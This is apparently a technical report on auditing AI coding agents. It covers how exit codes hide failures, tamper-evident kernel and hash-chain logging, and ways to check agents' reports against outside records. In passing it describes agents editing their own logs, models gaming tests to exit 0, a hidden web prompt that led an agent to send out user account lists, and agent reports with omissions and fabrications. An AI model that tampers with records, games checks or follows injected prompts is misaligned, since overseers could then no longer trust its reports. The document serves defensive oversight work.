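A program that exits with 256 reports 0, and one that exits with 257 reports 1. A homemade test script that uses the number of failures as its exit code would therefore report success after 256 failures.

Shells compress the information further, because they report exit codes and deaths by signal as a single number. GNU's *3.7.5 Exit Status*, part of the Bash manual, gives these conventions:

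| Number from Bash | Meaning |
|---|---|
| 126 | Bash found the command but could not execute it |
| 127 | Bash did not find the command |
| 128 + n | Signal n killed the command |

Signal 9 kills a process without giving it a chance to react, and Bash reports 137 (128 + 9), an example given in Red Hat's *Bash exit codes with special meanings*. Signal 15 asks a process to terminate, and Bash reports 143 if the process dies from it. Neither number identifies the sender. With a 137, the signal could have come from a person, from a harness enforcing a time limit, or from Linux when memory ran out.

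A program can also choose one of these numbers as its own exit code. According to Anthropic's documentation, Claude Code responds to signal 15 by stopping any running command, running its end-of-session scripts, and exiting with code 143. A parent that calls wait would presumably see a normal exit with code 143, but it would see signal 15 if the signal had killed the program. Someone who has only the shell's number can't tell the two cases apart. According to a proposal in the tracker of the Austin Group, which maintains POSIX, the standard requires only a value above 128 for a death by signal. The proposal would have given shells a separate variable for how a program ended.

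Software between the shell and the log may assign its own exit codes. The source code of codex_wrapper, a library for running Codex, on docs.rs gives −1 as the exit code when a signal kills the process. Another agent runtime on docs.rs uses 124 for a timeout. A −1 or 124 in a harness record may therefore be a number that no process exited with.

### The program decides what its code means

By convention, 0 means success, and each program defines what the other 255 values mean. The table compares four programs, using GNU's manual for the text-search tool grep, pytest's *Exit codes*, *Exit code* for the web-transfer tool curl, and Vaughan's (2026) guide to Codex, *Codex CLI Exit Codes and Error Handling*.

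| Code | grep | pytest | curl | Codex |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | A line matched | All tests passed | The operation went as planned | The agent ran to completion |
| 1 | No line matched | Some tests failed | Unsupported protocol | Runtime error, such as a failed login |
| 2 | An error occurred | The user interrupted the run | curl failed to initialize | Invalid arguments |
| 5 | Not listed | pytest found no tests to run | curl could not find the proxy | Not listed |

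If an agent searches a test log for the word "FAILED" and grep returns 1, the log has no such line. That is good news if the log is complete, but a harness that treats every non-zero code as an error would record a failed command. A harness can also miss a real error when the agent uses grep's quiet option, because grep then returns 0 if it finds a match, even if it also hit an error such as a file it couldn't read.

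Pytest exits with code 5 when it finds no tests to run. Suppose an agent asks it to run only the tests whose names contain "dates", and no test has such a name. The agent could correctly report that no tests failed, even though none ran. A script that checks only for code 1, which indicates test failures, would miss this case.

If an agent uses curl to post a release notice and the server replies with error 500, curl exits with 0 by default because it completed the exchange. According to curl's *--fail* page, that option makes curl exit with 22 for responses of 400 and above, but it can miss some errors, especially 401 and 407, which concern authentication. To support a claim that a service accepted a request, the outcome entry should therefore include the server's response code as well as curl's exit code.

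The meanings of exit codes can change between versions of a program. The pytest 9.0 documentation lists six exit codes, while the development documentation adds a seventh, code 6, for a run that exceeds a set number of warnings. An auditor who looks up a code needs to know which version ran.

### How a failing status becomes 0

Agents often shorten a command's output to save space in the model's context. Suppose the agent in the date-reading case runs its tests like this:

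```
pytest tests/ | tail -n 3
```

The vertical bar makes a pipeline that feeds pytest's output into tail, which prints the last three lines. If one test fails, the layers report the following.

| Process that ends | Process that collects its status | Status |
|---|---|---|
| pytest | Bash | 1 |
| tail | Bash | 0 |
| Bash | The harness | 0 |
| The harness, after the agent finishes | The script that started the agent | 0 |

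Bash runs each command in a pipeline as a separate process, and GNU's *3.2.3 Pipelines* explains that the pipeline's exit status is that of its last command. Here the status is tail's, and it shows only that tail printed three lines. The output would normally still include pytest's count of failures, so the agent could notice them, but a check based on the status recorded by the harness would miss them. In an example from the tutorial site Baeldung, a script exits with 5, but piping its output into a successful grep gives the pipeline a status of 0.

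Bash has a pipefail option that changes this rule. When it is on, a pipeline returns the status of the rightmost command that failed, or 0 if none did, according to the manual text that Tiger Computing quotes. The option isn't available in every shell. Dash, which some Linux systems use for their scripts, did not support it when someone asked for it in the Austin Group's *Add set -o pipefail*.

Even with pipefail, one number has to stand for several programs. OpenAI's documentation includes a pipeline that feeds the output of a project's tests into Codex for a summary, then into tee, which saves the summary to a file:

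```
npm test 2>&1 | codex exec "summarize the failing tests..." | tee test-summary.md
```

If the tests fail and everything else works, the pipeline returns 0 by default and usually 1 with pipefail. With pipefail, it also returns 1 if the tests pass but Codex fails with a runtime error, so only each command's separate status can distinguish failing tests from a failed summary. Pipefail can also report a failure when the user got the output they wanted. If a program keeps writing after the next command has stopped reading, signal 13 usually kills it, and pipefail makes the pipeline return 141.

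Several other common command forms replace the exit status. One test fails in each of these lines except the last, where pytest times out.

```
command line                      how pytest ends       status from the shell
pytest tests/                     exit code 1           1
pytest tests/ || true             exit code 1           0
pytest tests/; echo finished      exit code 1           0
pytest tests/ &                   exit code 1, later    0
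timeout 60 pytest tests/          signal 15             124
```

The program "true" does nothing and exits with 0. Adding "|| true" after a command runs "true" if the command fails, so the line always exits with 0. Script writers use it for steps that are allowed to fail, such as deleting a file that may not exist. In the third line, the shell reports the status of echo because echo ran last. An auditor who has the exact command text can spot all these forms, which is another reason to record the arguments in full.

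The "&" starts pytest in the background. The shell returns 0 because it started the job, and it gets pytest's exit status only if it later waits for the job. If the shell ends first, the status goes to whichever process becomes pytest's new parent. Background jobs may also never finish. When Claude Code runs from a script, it terminates background shell commands about five seconds after the final result, once its input has closed. A background test run that takes a minute would then end without a pass or fail result, even if Claude Code itself exits with 0.

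The 124 in the last line comes from `timeout`, which stops another program after a set time. It shows that pytest ran out of time but not whether the tests pass. A harness with its own time limit should record that the limit expired, along with the status it collected after killing the process.

The exit status of a chain of commands may not show which one failed. CLI Agent Spec's *Exit Codes & Status Signaling*, a set of recommendations for command-line tools that agents use, gives the example of three commands joined by "&&", which runs each command only if the previous one succeeded. A non-zero status means only that one of the three failed. If the agent joins an installation step to a test run and gets a status of 1, the tests may have failed or may never have started.

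### Wrapper scripts

A wrapper script starts another program and decides what to report about it. Vaughan's guide includes a wrapper for automated code review on GitHub. If Codex fails with a runtime error, the script prints a warning, skips the check on review findings and exits with 0, so that an unreliable connection to the model doesn't block developers. This is a reasonable choice, but it means that the review step on a pull request can succeed when no review took place.

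Another script in the guide loses the status by accident. It is supposed to try Codex up to three times but stop at once on code 2, since invalid arguments will not fix themselves. In outline:

```
if codex exec ...; then
    break
fi
EXIT_CODE=$?
if [ "$EXIT_CODE" -eq 2 ]; then exit 2; fi
```

"$?" holds the exit status of the last command. By the time the script reads it, that command is the whole "if" statement, and in Bash an "if" statement returns 0 when its condition fails and there is no "else" branch. EXIT_CODE is therefore always 0. The script repeats the faulty command three times and then exits with 1, which its caller would take for a runtime error. Saving the status inside an "else" branch would fix this.

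### The agent program's own status

The exit status of an agent program such as Codex or Claude Code shows whether the run succeeded, not whether the agent's work is correct. According to Anthropic's documentation, Claude Code exits with 0 on success and with a non-zero code when the run fails. If a user's configuration includes an invalid entry for an outside tool server, for example, Claude Code skips the entry, continues without those tools and can still exit with 0. Vaughan notes that Codex also exits with 0 after writing faulty code.

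An agent's run normally ends when the model stops requesting actions and writes its final message, so an exit status of 0 from the agent program partly reflects the model's own judgment that it has finished. That makes the status less independent of the model's account of its work than a test program's exit status would be.

*The pipeline that succeeded without doing the work*, from the developers of the agent framework ConnectOnion, describes a failure of this kind. They had scheduled four agent jobs to run in sequence overnight. The first job used up its allowed number of steps and printed "Task incomplete", but its program exited with 0. The scheduler treated that as success and started the other three jobs, which depended on work the first had not finished. ConnectOnion now exits with a non-zero code when an agent runs out of steps, and it adds a field that gives the reason for stopping.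 An agent that stops by itself still exits with 0, whether or not its work is complete.

In another case, a user asked Codex 0.147.0 for six images in a workspace. Codex exited with 0, but none of the six requested files existed, and two images appeared in Codex's default location. Aident AI's *Codex Exec Exits 0 but No Image?* summarizes the original report, issue 37717 in the Codex project. The report also mentions a timeout in a component that manages child processes, but Aident AI, which sells an image-generation service for agents, cautions that an open issue does not establish the cause. This is one user's report at second hand, but it is a useful illustration because a check for six non-empty files would have caught the fault whatever its cause.

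A session can also do its work successfully and still return a failing exit code. *When Exit Codes Lie* (Bob, 2026) describes a Codex session that chose a task, committed two fixes and pushed them to the remote repository, then exited with 126. The monitoring system recorded a failure. Because the system used past results to decide which combinations of harness and model to run, each false failure made a productive combination less likely to get more work.

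Bob suggests that the harness failed while shutting down, perhaps because of a race condition, a cleanup script or a missing command. The post doesn't name the command that failed. By Bash's convention, a missing command would have returned 127, while 126 indicates a command that existed but could not run. The post also includes no session log, so readers have only the author's word for what the session accomplished.

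Bob's solution is a wrapper that counts new commits after the agent exits. If there is at least one and the exit code isn't 124, the wrapper changes the status to 0. This corrects the false failure, but an agent that commits broken code and then crashes would also count as successful. The wrapper counts commits in the local copy, so they may not have reached the remote repository. It stores the original exit code next to the changed one. An auditor should use the original for claims about how the process ended, and inspect the remote repository for claims about the push.

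Some harnesses report more than an exit status. Codex can print a stream of events that includes separate entries for failed turns and commands. Aident AI recommends checking this stream, the exit status and the files separately. Vaughan adds a script that reruns the tests when the agent finishes a turn, so the script gets a status directly from the test command. However, it reruns them only if the agent's last message contains "fixed", "resolved" or "passing", so a message that just said "Done" would not trigger the check.

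### A capture procedure

A reliable record begins with the process that starts the command. The following procedure suits a harness or a separate program that runs commands for the agent.

1. Start the program directly, without a shell, if the command allows it.
2. Before the start, save the full path of the program, its exact arguments, the working directory, the program's version and hash, and the start time.
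3. Wait for that child by its process identifier.
4. Save the end time and how the process ended, with the exit code and the signal number in separate fields. Note whether a time limit expired.
5. If the wait fails, save "status unavailable" and never a default of 0.
6. For a pipeline, do this for every program in it.
7. If a later script translates the status, keep the original as well.

The full path matters because a name such as "pytest" can refer to different programs on the same machine, including one the agent has just written. A hash shows whether the file at that path has changed. For pytest, that file is usually a short launcher that loads the real code from elsewhere, so its hash may stay the same after an upgrade. The record therefore also needs the package version or a hash of the installed package.

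Linking a result to a version of the code requires both the start and end times. If a test run began before the agent's last edit and ended after it, the run may have loaded old versions of some files and new versions of others. The duration is also useful. If a test suite that usually takes two minutes exits with 0 after half a second, an auditor should find out how many tests ran.

Each program in a pipeline needs its own status because its neighbors can fail independently. A harness can start the programs itself and connect them, which makes it the parent of each. If it has to use Bash, the shell keeps the individual statuses in a list called PIPESTATUS, but only until the next command:

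```
pytest tests/ 2>&1 | tee test.log
codes=("${PIPESTATUS[@]}")
```

With one failing test, the list "codes" contains 1 and 0. The second line has to come immediately after the pipeline because even printing a message in between would replace the exit codes it reads. A script that combines pipefail with "set -e", which ends the script at the first failure, would stop before the second line, so it has to switch "set -e" off for the test run.

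An outcome entry for this pipeline might look as follows, with some fields left out and the hash shortened.

```
{"type": "outcome", "intent": 63, "dir": "/work/dates",
 "start": "2026-10-05T14:21:30.114Z", "end": "2026-10-05T14:21:42.870Z",
 "timed_out": false, "shell_status": 0,
 "parts": [
   {"program": "/work/dates/.venv/bin/pytest", "version": "9.0",
    "hash": "sha256:51ab...", "args": ["tests/"], "exit_code": 1, "signal": null},
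   {"program": "/usr/bin/tee", "args": ["test.log"], "exit_code": 0, "signal": null}]}
```

A reader can see from the log entry why the harness's own transcript might show 0 for a test run that failed. But the extra fields give no protection if a command can alter the log or replace the shell that reports PIPESTATUS. In that case, the recorder has to run somewhere the agent can't change it, such as the operating system's kernel.

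### What a status supports

An exit code of 0 supports the claim that the process ended and reported success by its own convention. Whether it supports any further claim depends on the program and the claim.

| Recorded ending | Supports | Contradicts | Leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| pytest exited with 0 | "pytest reported success" | "pytest crashed" | "The function reads dates properly" |
| pytest exited with 1 | "At least one test failed" | "All tests passed in this run" | "My edit caused the failure" |
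| pytest exited with 5 | "No tests failed" | "I ran the date tests in this run" | "The date tests would pass" |
| Signal 9 killed pytest | "The test run stopped early" | "The test run finished normally" | "No test had failed by then" |
| Codex exited with 0 | "Codex ended without reporting an error" | "Codex rejected its arguments" | "All six images are in the folder" |

These verdicts depend on an accurate record of the run the agent is describing. An exit status of 1 from the second of five test runs does not contradict "all tests pass" if the agent wrote that after the fifth run.

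Pytest can also exit with 0 when tests were skipped, because it doesn't count skips as failures, or when the test suite never covered the fault. Models in training have made test processes exit with 0 without passing the tests. To check a claim that the code is correct, someone has to examine what the tests checked or run tests that the agent could not change.

A non-zero exit code shows that the program reported something other than success, but the program may still have had an effect. For example, a deployment script can copy the new version to every server and then exit with a non-zero code because it failed to delete a temporary file. When curl times out waiting for a reply, it exits with 28. The log then records a definite exit code, but the auditor still has to check with the service to find out whether it carried out the request.

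## Keeping the record outside the agent's control

An agent that can write to its own log can change a recorded exit code from 1 to 0. Agents often have this access, for example on a developer's laptop, where they usually run under the developer's account and can edit any file the developer can, including the harness's transcript. Recording the run from somewhere the agent can't reach prevents this, but a recorder in any such place can capture only part of the run.

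### Five places to record

A recorder can work in any of these positions. A gateway here means a server through which requests to outside services pass.

| Position | What it records | What it misses | Who must be trustworthy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inside the harness | Model replies, tool calls, returned output | What a program does after the harness starts it | The harness and anyone who can change it |
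| At the model connection | Text sent to the model, and its replies | Whether the harness carried out a request | Whoever runs the recorder |
| In the operating system's kernel | Processes, file operations and network connections on one machine | Purposes, and effects on other machines | The kernel and anyone with administrator rights |
| At a gateway | Requests that pass through it | Local actions, and requests by another route | The gateway's operator |
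| At the receiving service | Requests it received and how it handled them | Everything the agent did elsewhere | The service |

*Log Analysis for LLM-Based Agents* (Wang, Sun and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 90 studies, reports that most agent logging takes place inside the harness or the framework around it. Logging there is convenient because the harness already has the context, such as which agent made a call and for which task. Outside recorders capture activity that the harness misses, but someone then has to work out which of the agent's actions caused each event. Wang and colleagues found only a few approaches that combined inside and outside recording.

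Combining records from different positions can also show where an error arose when neither record could show it alone. Suppose the kernel's record shows that pytest exited with 1, but the record of the model connection shows that the harness sent the model a message saying all tests passed. In that case, the harness altered or misreported the result, and the model repeated what it received.

### Recording in the kernel with eBPF

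The kernel is the core of the operating system. To open a file, start a process or connect to a network, a program has to make a request to the kernel, called a system call. Linux has a facility called eBPF, which a recorder can use to run small, checked programs inside the kernel when chosen events occur.

1. A program with administrator rights asks the kernel to load the recorder's code.
2. The kernel's verifier analyzes the code and rejects it unless it can establish, among other things, that the code will finish and will access only valid memory.
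3. The kernel attaches the code to a hook, such as the start of a process or the end of a write.
4. Each time that event occurs, the kernel runs the code, which copies details such as the process identifier and file name into a buffer.
5. An ordinary program outside the kernel reads the buffer and saves the events.

None of this requires a change to the agent or its harness. The kernel also has a hook that runs when a process ends, where a recorder can read the exit status before any parent process collects it. In the earlier pipeline of pytest and tail, the recorder could save both programs' statuses, not just the one the shell passes on.

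The kernel does not wait for events to be saved, so if they arrive faster than the outside program reads them, the buffer fills and new events are lost. The recorder therefore has to count lost events, or an auditor can't tell whether a gap in the record means that nothing happened. Such a record is a write-ahead log only if something blocks each action until its entry has been safely stored.

### AgentSight and Agent-Warden

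*AgentSight* (Zheng, Yu and colleagues, 2025) records activity both in the kernel and at the agent's connection to its model. Traffic on that connection is normally encrypted, so AgentSight attaches eBPF programs to functions in encryption libraries such as OpenSSL, where the text is still readable. It would miss traffic that a program encrypts in some other way. Other eBPF programs report new processes, opened files and network connections. AgentSight tracks the processes that descend from the agent and discards other events before they leave the kernel.

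The team timed three tasks with Claude Code, running each three times with AgentSight and three times without.

| Task | Without AgentSight | With AgentSight | Added time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Understanding a repository | 127.98 s | 132.33 s | 3.4% |
| Writing code | 22.54 s | 23.64 s | 4.9% |
| Compiling a repository | 92.40 s | 92.72 s | 0.4% |

The average was 2.9%. With so few runs, ordinary variation in the model's response time could explain part of the difference. Zheng and colleagues also present three case studies but did not measure what share of an agent's actions AgentSight records.

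An agent's influence can also spread through files to programs it never started. *Agent-Warden* (Cui, Gu and colleagues, 2026) tracks this by marking the agent's process. Child processes inherit the mark, a marked process passes it to any file it writes, and any process that reads a marked file gets it too. When a marked child ends, its parent receives the mark.

In a test of Agent-Warden, an agent started a script that wrote a temporary file and renamed it. An unrelated monitoring script on the same machine then read the file. Langfuse, a tracing tool that works inside the agent application, had no record connecting that read to the agent. Agent-Warden reconstructed the whole chain in all 120 runs, which covered two types of processor and two ways of storing the marks. The runs all repeated one scripted scenario, so they show that the method is repeatable but not how much of an agent's ordinary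 activity it would capture. Agent-Warden added between 0.2% and 3.5% to the running time of a rapid series of process and file operations.

Agent-Warden records reads, writes and renames of regular files, but not deletions, network connections or data passed through pipes. It also misses changes that a program makes to a file by mapping it into memory. Because it records only operations that succeeded, an auditor could use its record to show that an agent overwrote a protected file, but not that the agent tried to and was refused.

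Cui and colleagues assume that the kernel and the program that loads the recorder are trustworthy, and that the agent has not gained kernel-level privileges. Zheng and colleagues say that AgentSight records at tamper-proof boundaries, but this is true only under similar assumptions. An agent that can run commands as an administrator could remove the eBPF programs or stop the program that saves their events.

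### From a system call to its purpose

A kernel event shows that a process opened a file or started a program, but not why. Zheng and colleagues give the example of an agent told to find and fix a bug in a login module. In the kernel, this might appear as some opened files and runs of the compiler and Python. An agent inserting a backdoor could produce the same events. The kernel's record could therefore support "I compiled the module after my last edit", but not "I fixed the bug".

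AgentSight tries to close this gap by linking events to the model's replies. It uses the ancestry of each process, the time since the reply (a window of 100 to 500 milliseconds) and matching text, such as a file name that appears in both. It then uses another language model to check whether the linked events fit the task.

In one case study, an agent was building a C project whose instructions led it to a web page with a hidden prompt. The prompt made the agent send the machine's list of user accounts to an outside server. AgentSight recorded 521 events and merged them into 37, which the second model classified as inconsistent with the agent's stated goal. The events are evidence of what the agent did, but the inconsistency with its goal is a model's interpretation. One successful case doesn't show how often that model would raise a false alarm.

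Cui and colleagues don't try to infer purposes. A parent process receives a mark when its child ends, whether or not the parent used anything the child produced, so a mark shows possible influence but does not prove that data passed between them.

### Hash chains, signatures and outside timestamps

Even if the agent can't reach the recorder, someone might change the log later. A hash chain, in which each entry includes the hash of the one before it, can reveal some changes. The example below uses invented four-character hashes, though real ones are much longer.

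| Entry | Content | Previous hash | Hash of this entry |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Agent edited dates.py | 0000 | 7c1e |
| 2 | pytest exited with 1 | 7c1e | e20b |
| 3 | Agent sent its report | e20b | 45d9 |

Suppose a forger wants the log to show that the tests passed.

1. The forger changes the exit code in entry 2 to 0. The hash of entry 2 becomes 93af, but entry 3 still contains e20b, so a check of the chain fails.
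2. The forger writes 93af into entry 3, whose own hash becomes d816. The chain is consistent again and the check passes, because anyone can compute a hash.
3. If the recorder had signed every hash with a private key, the forger would also need signatures for 93af and d816. Only someone with the key can make them, but the operator of the log may well have it.
4. If the recorder had sent 45d9 to an outside timestamp service at 14:22, and the auditor had kept the signed reply, the forged log would not match it. Having the recorder's key would not help the forger.

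The three methods reveal different changes.

| Change | Chain alone | Chain with signed hashes | Chain with 45d9 timestamped outside |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forger alters entry 2 and leaves the hashes alone | Revealed | Revealed | Revealed |
| Forger alters entry 2 and recomputes the hashes | Missed | Revealed, unless the forger has the key | Revealed |
| Forger removes entry 3 | Missed | Missed | Revealed |
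| Recorder never entered the test run | Missed | Missed | Missed |

The last row follows from the earlier proof that a signed log can be incomplete. The timestamp shows only that the hash existed by 14:22, so the operator could have rewritten the log before then.

### Untrusted machines and untrusted loggers

Schneier and Kelsey (1999), in *Secure Audit Logs to Support Computer Forensics*, addressed the case of a log on a machine that an attacker might later take over. The machine begins with a secret key that it shares with a trusted machine elsewhere. It uses the current key to compute an authentication code for each entry, then derives the next key and erases the old one:

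next key = hash("Increment Hash", current key)

An attacker who takes over after entry 3 finds only the key for entry 4. Recovering the earlier keys would mean reversing the hash, which is infeasible, so the attacker can't forge the first three entries. The attacker can still delete them, but the trusted machine will discover the loss when it next receives the log.

An earlier version of the paper, *Cryptographic Support for Secure Logs on Untrusted Machines*, describes the limits of any such method. After the takeover, the attacker controls what the machine logs. Cryptography also can't prevent deletion, which can only be prevented by writing entries to a medium that nobody can erase, such as a paper printout. If the machine has a fast and reliable connection to the trusted machine, it can send each entry there as soon as it is written. Most agents already need a network connection to reach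 their model, so sending entries to another machine is often simpler.

The logger itself may be dishonest from the start. Crosby and Wallach (2009), in *Efficient Data Structures for Tamper-Evident Logging*, make the logger sign a commitment after every new entry, which is a hash that fixes the whole log up to that point. Whoever submitted the entry passes the commitment to outside auditors, who can demand proof that an entry is in the log, or that a later commitment extends an earlier one without changing it. If the logger keeps two conflicting histories, known as a fork, the auditors can detect this by comparing the commitments they have received.

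A hash chain makes these proofs long, so Crosby and Wallach arrange the hashes in a tree, in which each hash covers the two below it. In a log of 80 million events, a proof that one event is present might take 800 MB with a chain but takes 3 KB with their tree. The method still requires at least one honest auditor, and it detects nothing if nobody asks for proofs.

### The Agent Flight Recorder

Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner (2026) apply these methods to agents in *Agent Flight Recorder*. Their recorder chains the entries, builds a tree over each batch of 100 and publishes one hash per batch on a public blockchain. They edited, deleted and reordered entries at ten positions in a log of 10,000, and created forks at ten positions. The table shows the share of changes that each arrangement detected.

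| Change | Chain | Chain and tree | Chain, tree and blockchain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Edited entry | 90% | 100% | 100% |
| Deleted entry | 90% | 100% | 100% |
| Reordered entries | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Fork | 0% | 0% | 100% |

The chain alone did not detect changes to the last entry, as it would not in the three-entry example. The tree detected them because it still had the entry's original hash. An attacker who controlled the whole machine could presumably rebuild the tree as well, and then only the published hash would expose the change.

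Recording took a median of about 48 microseconds and 512 bytes per event. For 100,000 events, the projected blockchain fees were $2.30 on a low-cost network built on Ethereum and $6,885 on Ethereum itself. At one event per second, a batch takes 100 seconds to fill, and an intruder could rewrite its entries until its hash is published.

Bindschaedler and colleagues say they don't aim for a complete record, since their recorder cannot capture an action that bypasses it. They intend the blockchain for disputes between parties that have not agreed on whom to trust. Parties that have agreed may find a timestamp authority or a shared public log cheaper and simpler, and for an internal audit they consider a hash chain on write-once storage sufficient. They did not test these alternatives, but a timestamp authority alone would not expose a fork, since it would stamp both versions of the log.

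### Receipts from the receiving service

*Notarized Agents* (Figuera, 2026) proposes a protocol called Sello, in which the service that receives an agent's request signs a receipt for it.

1. The agent calls the service with a signed authorization token that contains its owner's public encryption key. The agent can't substitute another key without invalidating the token's signature.
2. The service carries out the request or refuses it.
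3. The service writes a receipt with the type of action, hashes of the input and output, the result and the time.
4. The service encrypts the receipt so that only the owner can read it, signs it and submits it to a public log.
5. The owner looks up the receipts for that token, checks the signatures and decrypts the contents.

Neither the agent nor its harness has the service's signing key, so neither can forge a receipt. Receipts can also record refusals. If a database service refused a deletion, its receipt would contradict an agent's claim that it never tried to delete anything.

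On a laptop, creating a receipt took a median of about 0.45 milliseconds of computing time, and checking one took about 0.28 milliseconds. These times exclude sending the receipt to a public log over the network, which the service can do after it replies to the agent. A signed receipt was 467 bytes.

The main obstacle is that services have to cooperate. Figuera writes that no services had adopted Sello in 2026 and that they have no reason to do so yet. He suggests that regulation, or payment systems that require receipts, might give them one. A cooperating service could still issue false receipts on behalf of the agent's operator, or a thief could steal its signing key. To stop a thief from backdating forged receipts, Sello ignores the time written in a receipt and compares when the public log accepted it with when the service revoked the key.

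A receipt supports the claim that the service handled a request, but a missing receipt does not disprove it. The service may not issue receipts, or the public log may return only ten of the twenty matching receipts it holds. Sello also treats receipts as copies of one event if they come from the same second and have the same service key, token, action, input and output. Two real charges could therefore count as one if the service returned identical output for both, so receipts can't replace the service's own ledger.

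### Privacy and storage

An outside recorder may collect more than an audit needs. AgentSight copies decrypted model traffic, and an unfiltered kernel recorder on a shared machine would also record other people's programs. *When Agents Act Unwatched* (2026) recommends keeping records minimal enough to protect privacy and setting access and retention by role. A developer might see detailed errors, while a person affected by an action would see only that action, its claimed basis, who is responsible and how to seek a remedy.

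Bindschaedler and colleagues keep the content of events out of the hash chain and can encrypt each event under its own key. An auditor investigating three events out of a thousand then receives only those events' keys. Erasing an event is harder because its key is derived from a key for the whole batch, so deleting the event's key achieves little while the batch key exists. The operator has to destroy the batch's key material or re-encrypt it. Even then, the hash and details such as the tool name and time remain, and the team does not claim that this satisfies European data protection law.

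Encryption does not hide everything in a public log. Sello leaves the identifier of the service's key readable, along with a reference computed from the agent's token. An outsider could use these to see which services an agent called and how often.

At 512 bytes per event and one event per second, six months of recording would take about 8 GB of storage and incur projected blockchain fees of about $360 on the low-cost network. Full command output and kernel events would add much more. Old entries can also be awkward to remove, because deleting them from an ordinary chain looks like tampering. Crosby and Wallach's tree lets a logger delete old events under an agreed rule and prove that it removed no others.

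### The minimum separation

A developer who doubts only the agent's report needs less separation than a customer who also doubts the harness and the developer. A record meant to satisfy the customer has to meet at least four conditions.

The recorder needs its own user account or a separate machine. The agent and harness should run under a different account, without administrator rights, so they can't stop the recorder, edit its files or read its signing key.

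The agent and harness may be allowed to add entries, but not to change or remove them. For example, the harness can send entries to the recorder over a local connection, and only the recorder can open the log file. The recorder should assign the sequence numbers and times itself, because a faulty harness could supply wrong ones.

The agent must not be able to bypass the recorder for any action the recorder is meant to cover. For email, the gateway can hold the mail password while a firewall blocks every other outgoing connection from the agent's account. For commands, a kernel recorder has to include background processes and any jobs the agent schedules for later. Someone should test the setup by trying to bypass the recorder, for example by connecting directly to a mail server, and checking that each attempt either fails or appears in the log. Passing these tests doesn't prove that there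 are no other gaps.

Someone other than the operator has to hold a copy of the log, or at least its latest hash. In the email example from Zhao and colleagues, the firm's agent log was signed and chained, but nobody outside the firm held a hash to compare it with. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) assigns the protection of logs to deployers, the organizations that put agents to use. That is sensible for daily operation, but it leaves the deployer in control of the log even when its own conduct is in question. An outside hash would expose later changes, but only a full copy could restore lost entries. Copies or hashes also have to be sent outside promptly, because the operator can still rewrite anything added since the last one.

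## Comparing the record with the agent's account

An outside recorder gives an auditor a second account of a run, but finding where the accounts differ usually takes two comparisons. The auditor first compares the harness record with the outside record to establish whether the transcript is complete and accurate, then compares the agent's report with both records. An auditor who skips the first comparison may check the report against a faulty transcript.

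### Matching in both directions

Reconciling two records of an agent's run means checking each entry in the first record against the second, then each entry in the second against the first.

1. Decide which kind of event, and which period, both records should cover.
2. Split each record into units of the same kind, such as one message from the model, one set of tool-call arguments or one tool output.
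3. Remove differences that come only from the file format, such as escape characters and extra spaces.
4. Match each unit in one record to a single unit in the other.
5. List the units in the outside record that have no match in the account. These are omissions.
6. List the units in the account that have no match in the outside record. These are fabrications, which never happened, or rewrites, which are altered versions of something that did.
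7. Set aside the differences that a rule written beforehand explains, and investigate the rest.

An invented version of the date-reading run shows all three faults.

| Outside record | Harness record | Finding |
|---|---|---|
| Model asks to edit dates.py | Model asks to edit dates.py | Match |
| Model asks to delete old_dates.py | No entry | Omission |
| Tool output: 1 failed, 11 passed | Tool output: 12 passed | Rewrite |
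| No entry | Model writes that it checked leap years | Fabrication |

A mismatch alone does not show which record is wrong. If the outside recorder lost events, a genuine entry in the harness record will look fabricated. If both records contain the same statement by the model, that shows only that the model wrote it.

Records are easier to match when they share an identifier. In the email example from Zhao and colleagues, three records match for one email (tx-19). The agent's log lists a grant, the authorization server logged a person's approval of that grant for the same recipient and attachment hash, and the gateway logged the delivery four seconds later with the same hash. Zhao and colleagues recommend that the agent's log give every email such an identifier. Without one, an auditor has to match records by time and content, which may not be enough to distinguish two identical emails sent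 within a minute.

Before a log from the operating system's kernel can be compared with the agent's account, it has to be divided into units. *AgentSpy* (2026), a system for comparing an agent's behavior between runs, does this with fixed rules. Each log entry lists the process, the system call, the resource used and the result. A program arranges the entries into a graph of commands, files and network hosts. The same log always produces the same graph, so two auditors would start from the same units without relying on a model's interpretation.

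### Matching a report against a log

An agent's report is prose, so it is harder to split and match than a transcript. When a claim named a file or command, Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich matched it to the first log entry that contained the name. For a negative claim, such as "I did not modify the config", their program checked that no log entry touched that file. These rules decided 45.2% of the verdicts. A language model decided most of the others, and the hand check described earlier showed that it was too lenient.

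Even a rule-based match can be weak evidence. A claim to have fixed dates.py would match an entry in which the agent only read the file, so the auditor has to check that the logged action is the kind the agent claimed. One agent in the study reported creating a pull request, but its log contained only commands that inspected an automated test run and read files. Another reported posting a review comment, and its log contained a single command that posted it.

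About a third of the claims in these reports concerned outcomes, such as "the bug is fixed". Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich recommend linking each of these claims to the action that verified the outcome, and marking the claim if the log contains no such action.

Looking for omissions is less useful here because the average report mentions only about one action in eleven. An auditor could restrict the search to actions a reader would want to know about. Of the 355,942 actions in the collection, 1,148 (0.3%) matched a pattern for hard-to-reverse commands, such as recursive deletions and forced pushes, which overwrite a remote repository's history. That is few enough to check each one against the report.

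### The Hearsay study

*Hearsay*, by Dai and colleagues, tested two-way matching between harness records and an outside ledger. The team began with the audit of sixteen agent frameworks mentioned earlier. A language model read each framework's source code at a fixed version and had to cite a file and line for every verdict. Thirteen frameworks kept nothing that an outsider could check. The other three kept only a log that they wrote themselves, and one of them added a checksum that it also computed. A model from another vendor reached the same overall result. People re-judged other parts of the audit but not this one. Claude Code was not in the sample because its source is not public.

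The team then ran five of the sixteen harnesses on fourteen programming tasks. Three were products for developers (aider, cline and opencode), and two were research harnesses (SWE-agent and mini-SWE-agent). Eight tasks used small new repositories that reproduced faults from real production incidents, and six came from SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark built from real bug reports. Each harness attempted each task twice, with at most seven minutes per attempt.

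| Model driving the agent | Harnesses | Runs | Main use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | All five | 140 | Testing readers and developing the matching rules |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | All five | 140 | Testing the check on new records |
| GPT-5.5 | aider, SWE-agent, mini-SWE-agent | 84 | Testing rules fixed before the runs |

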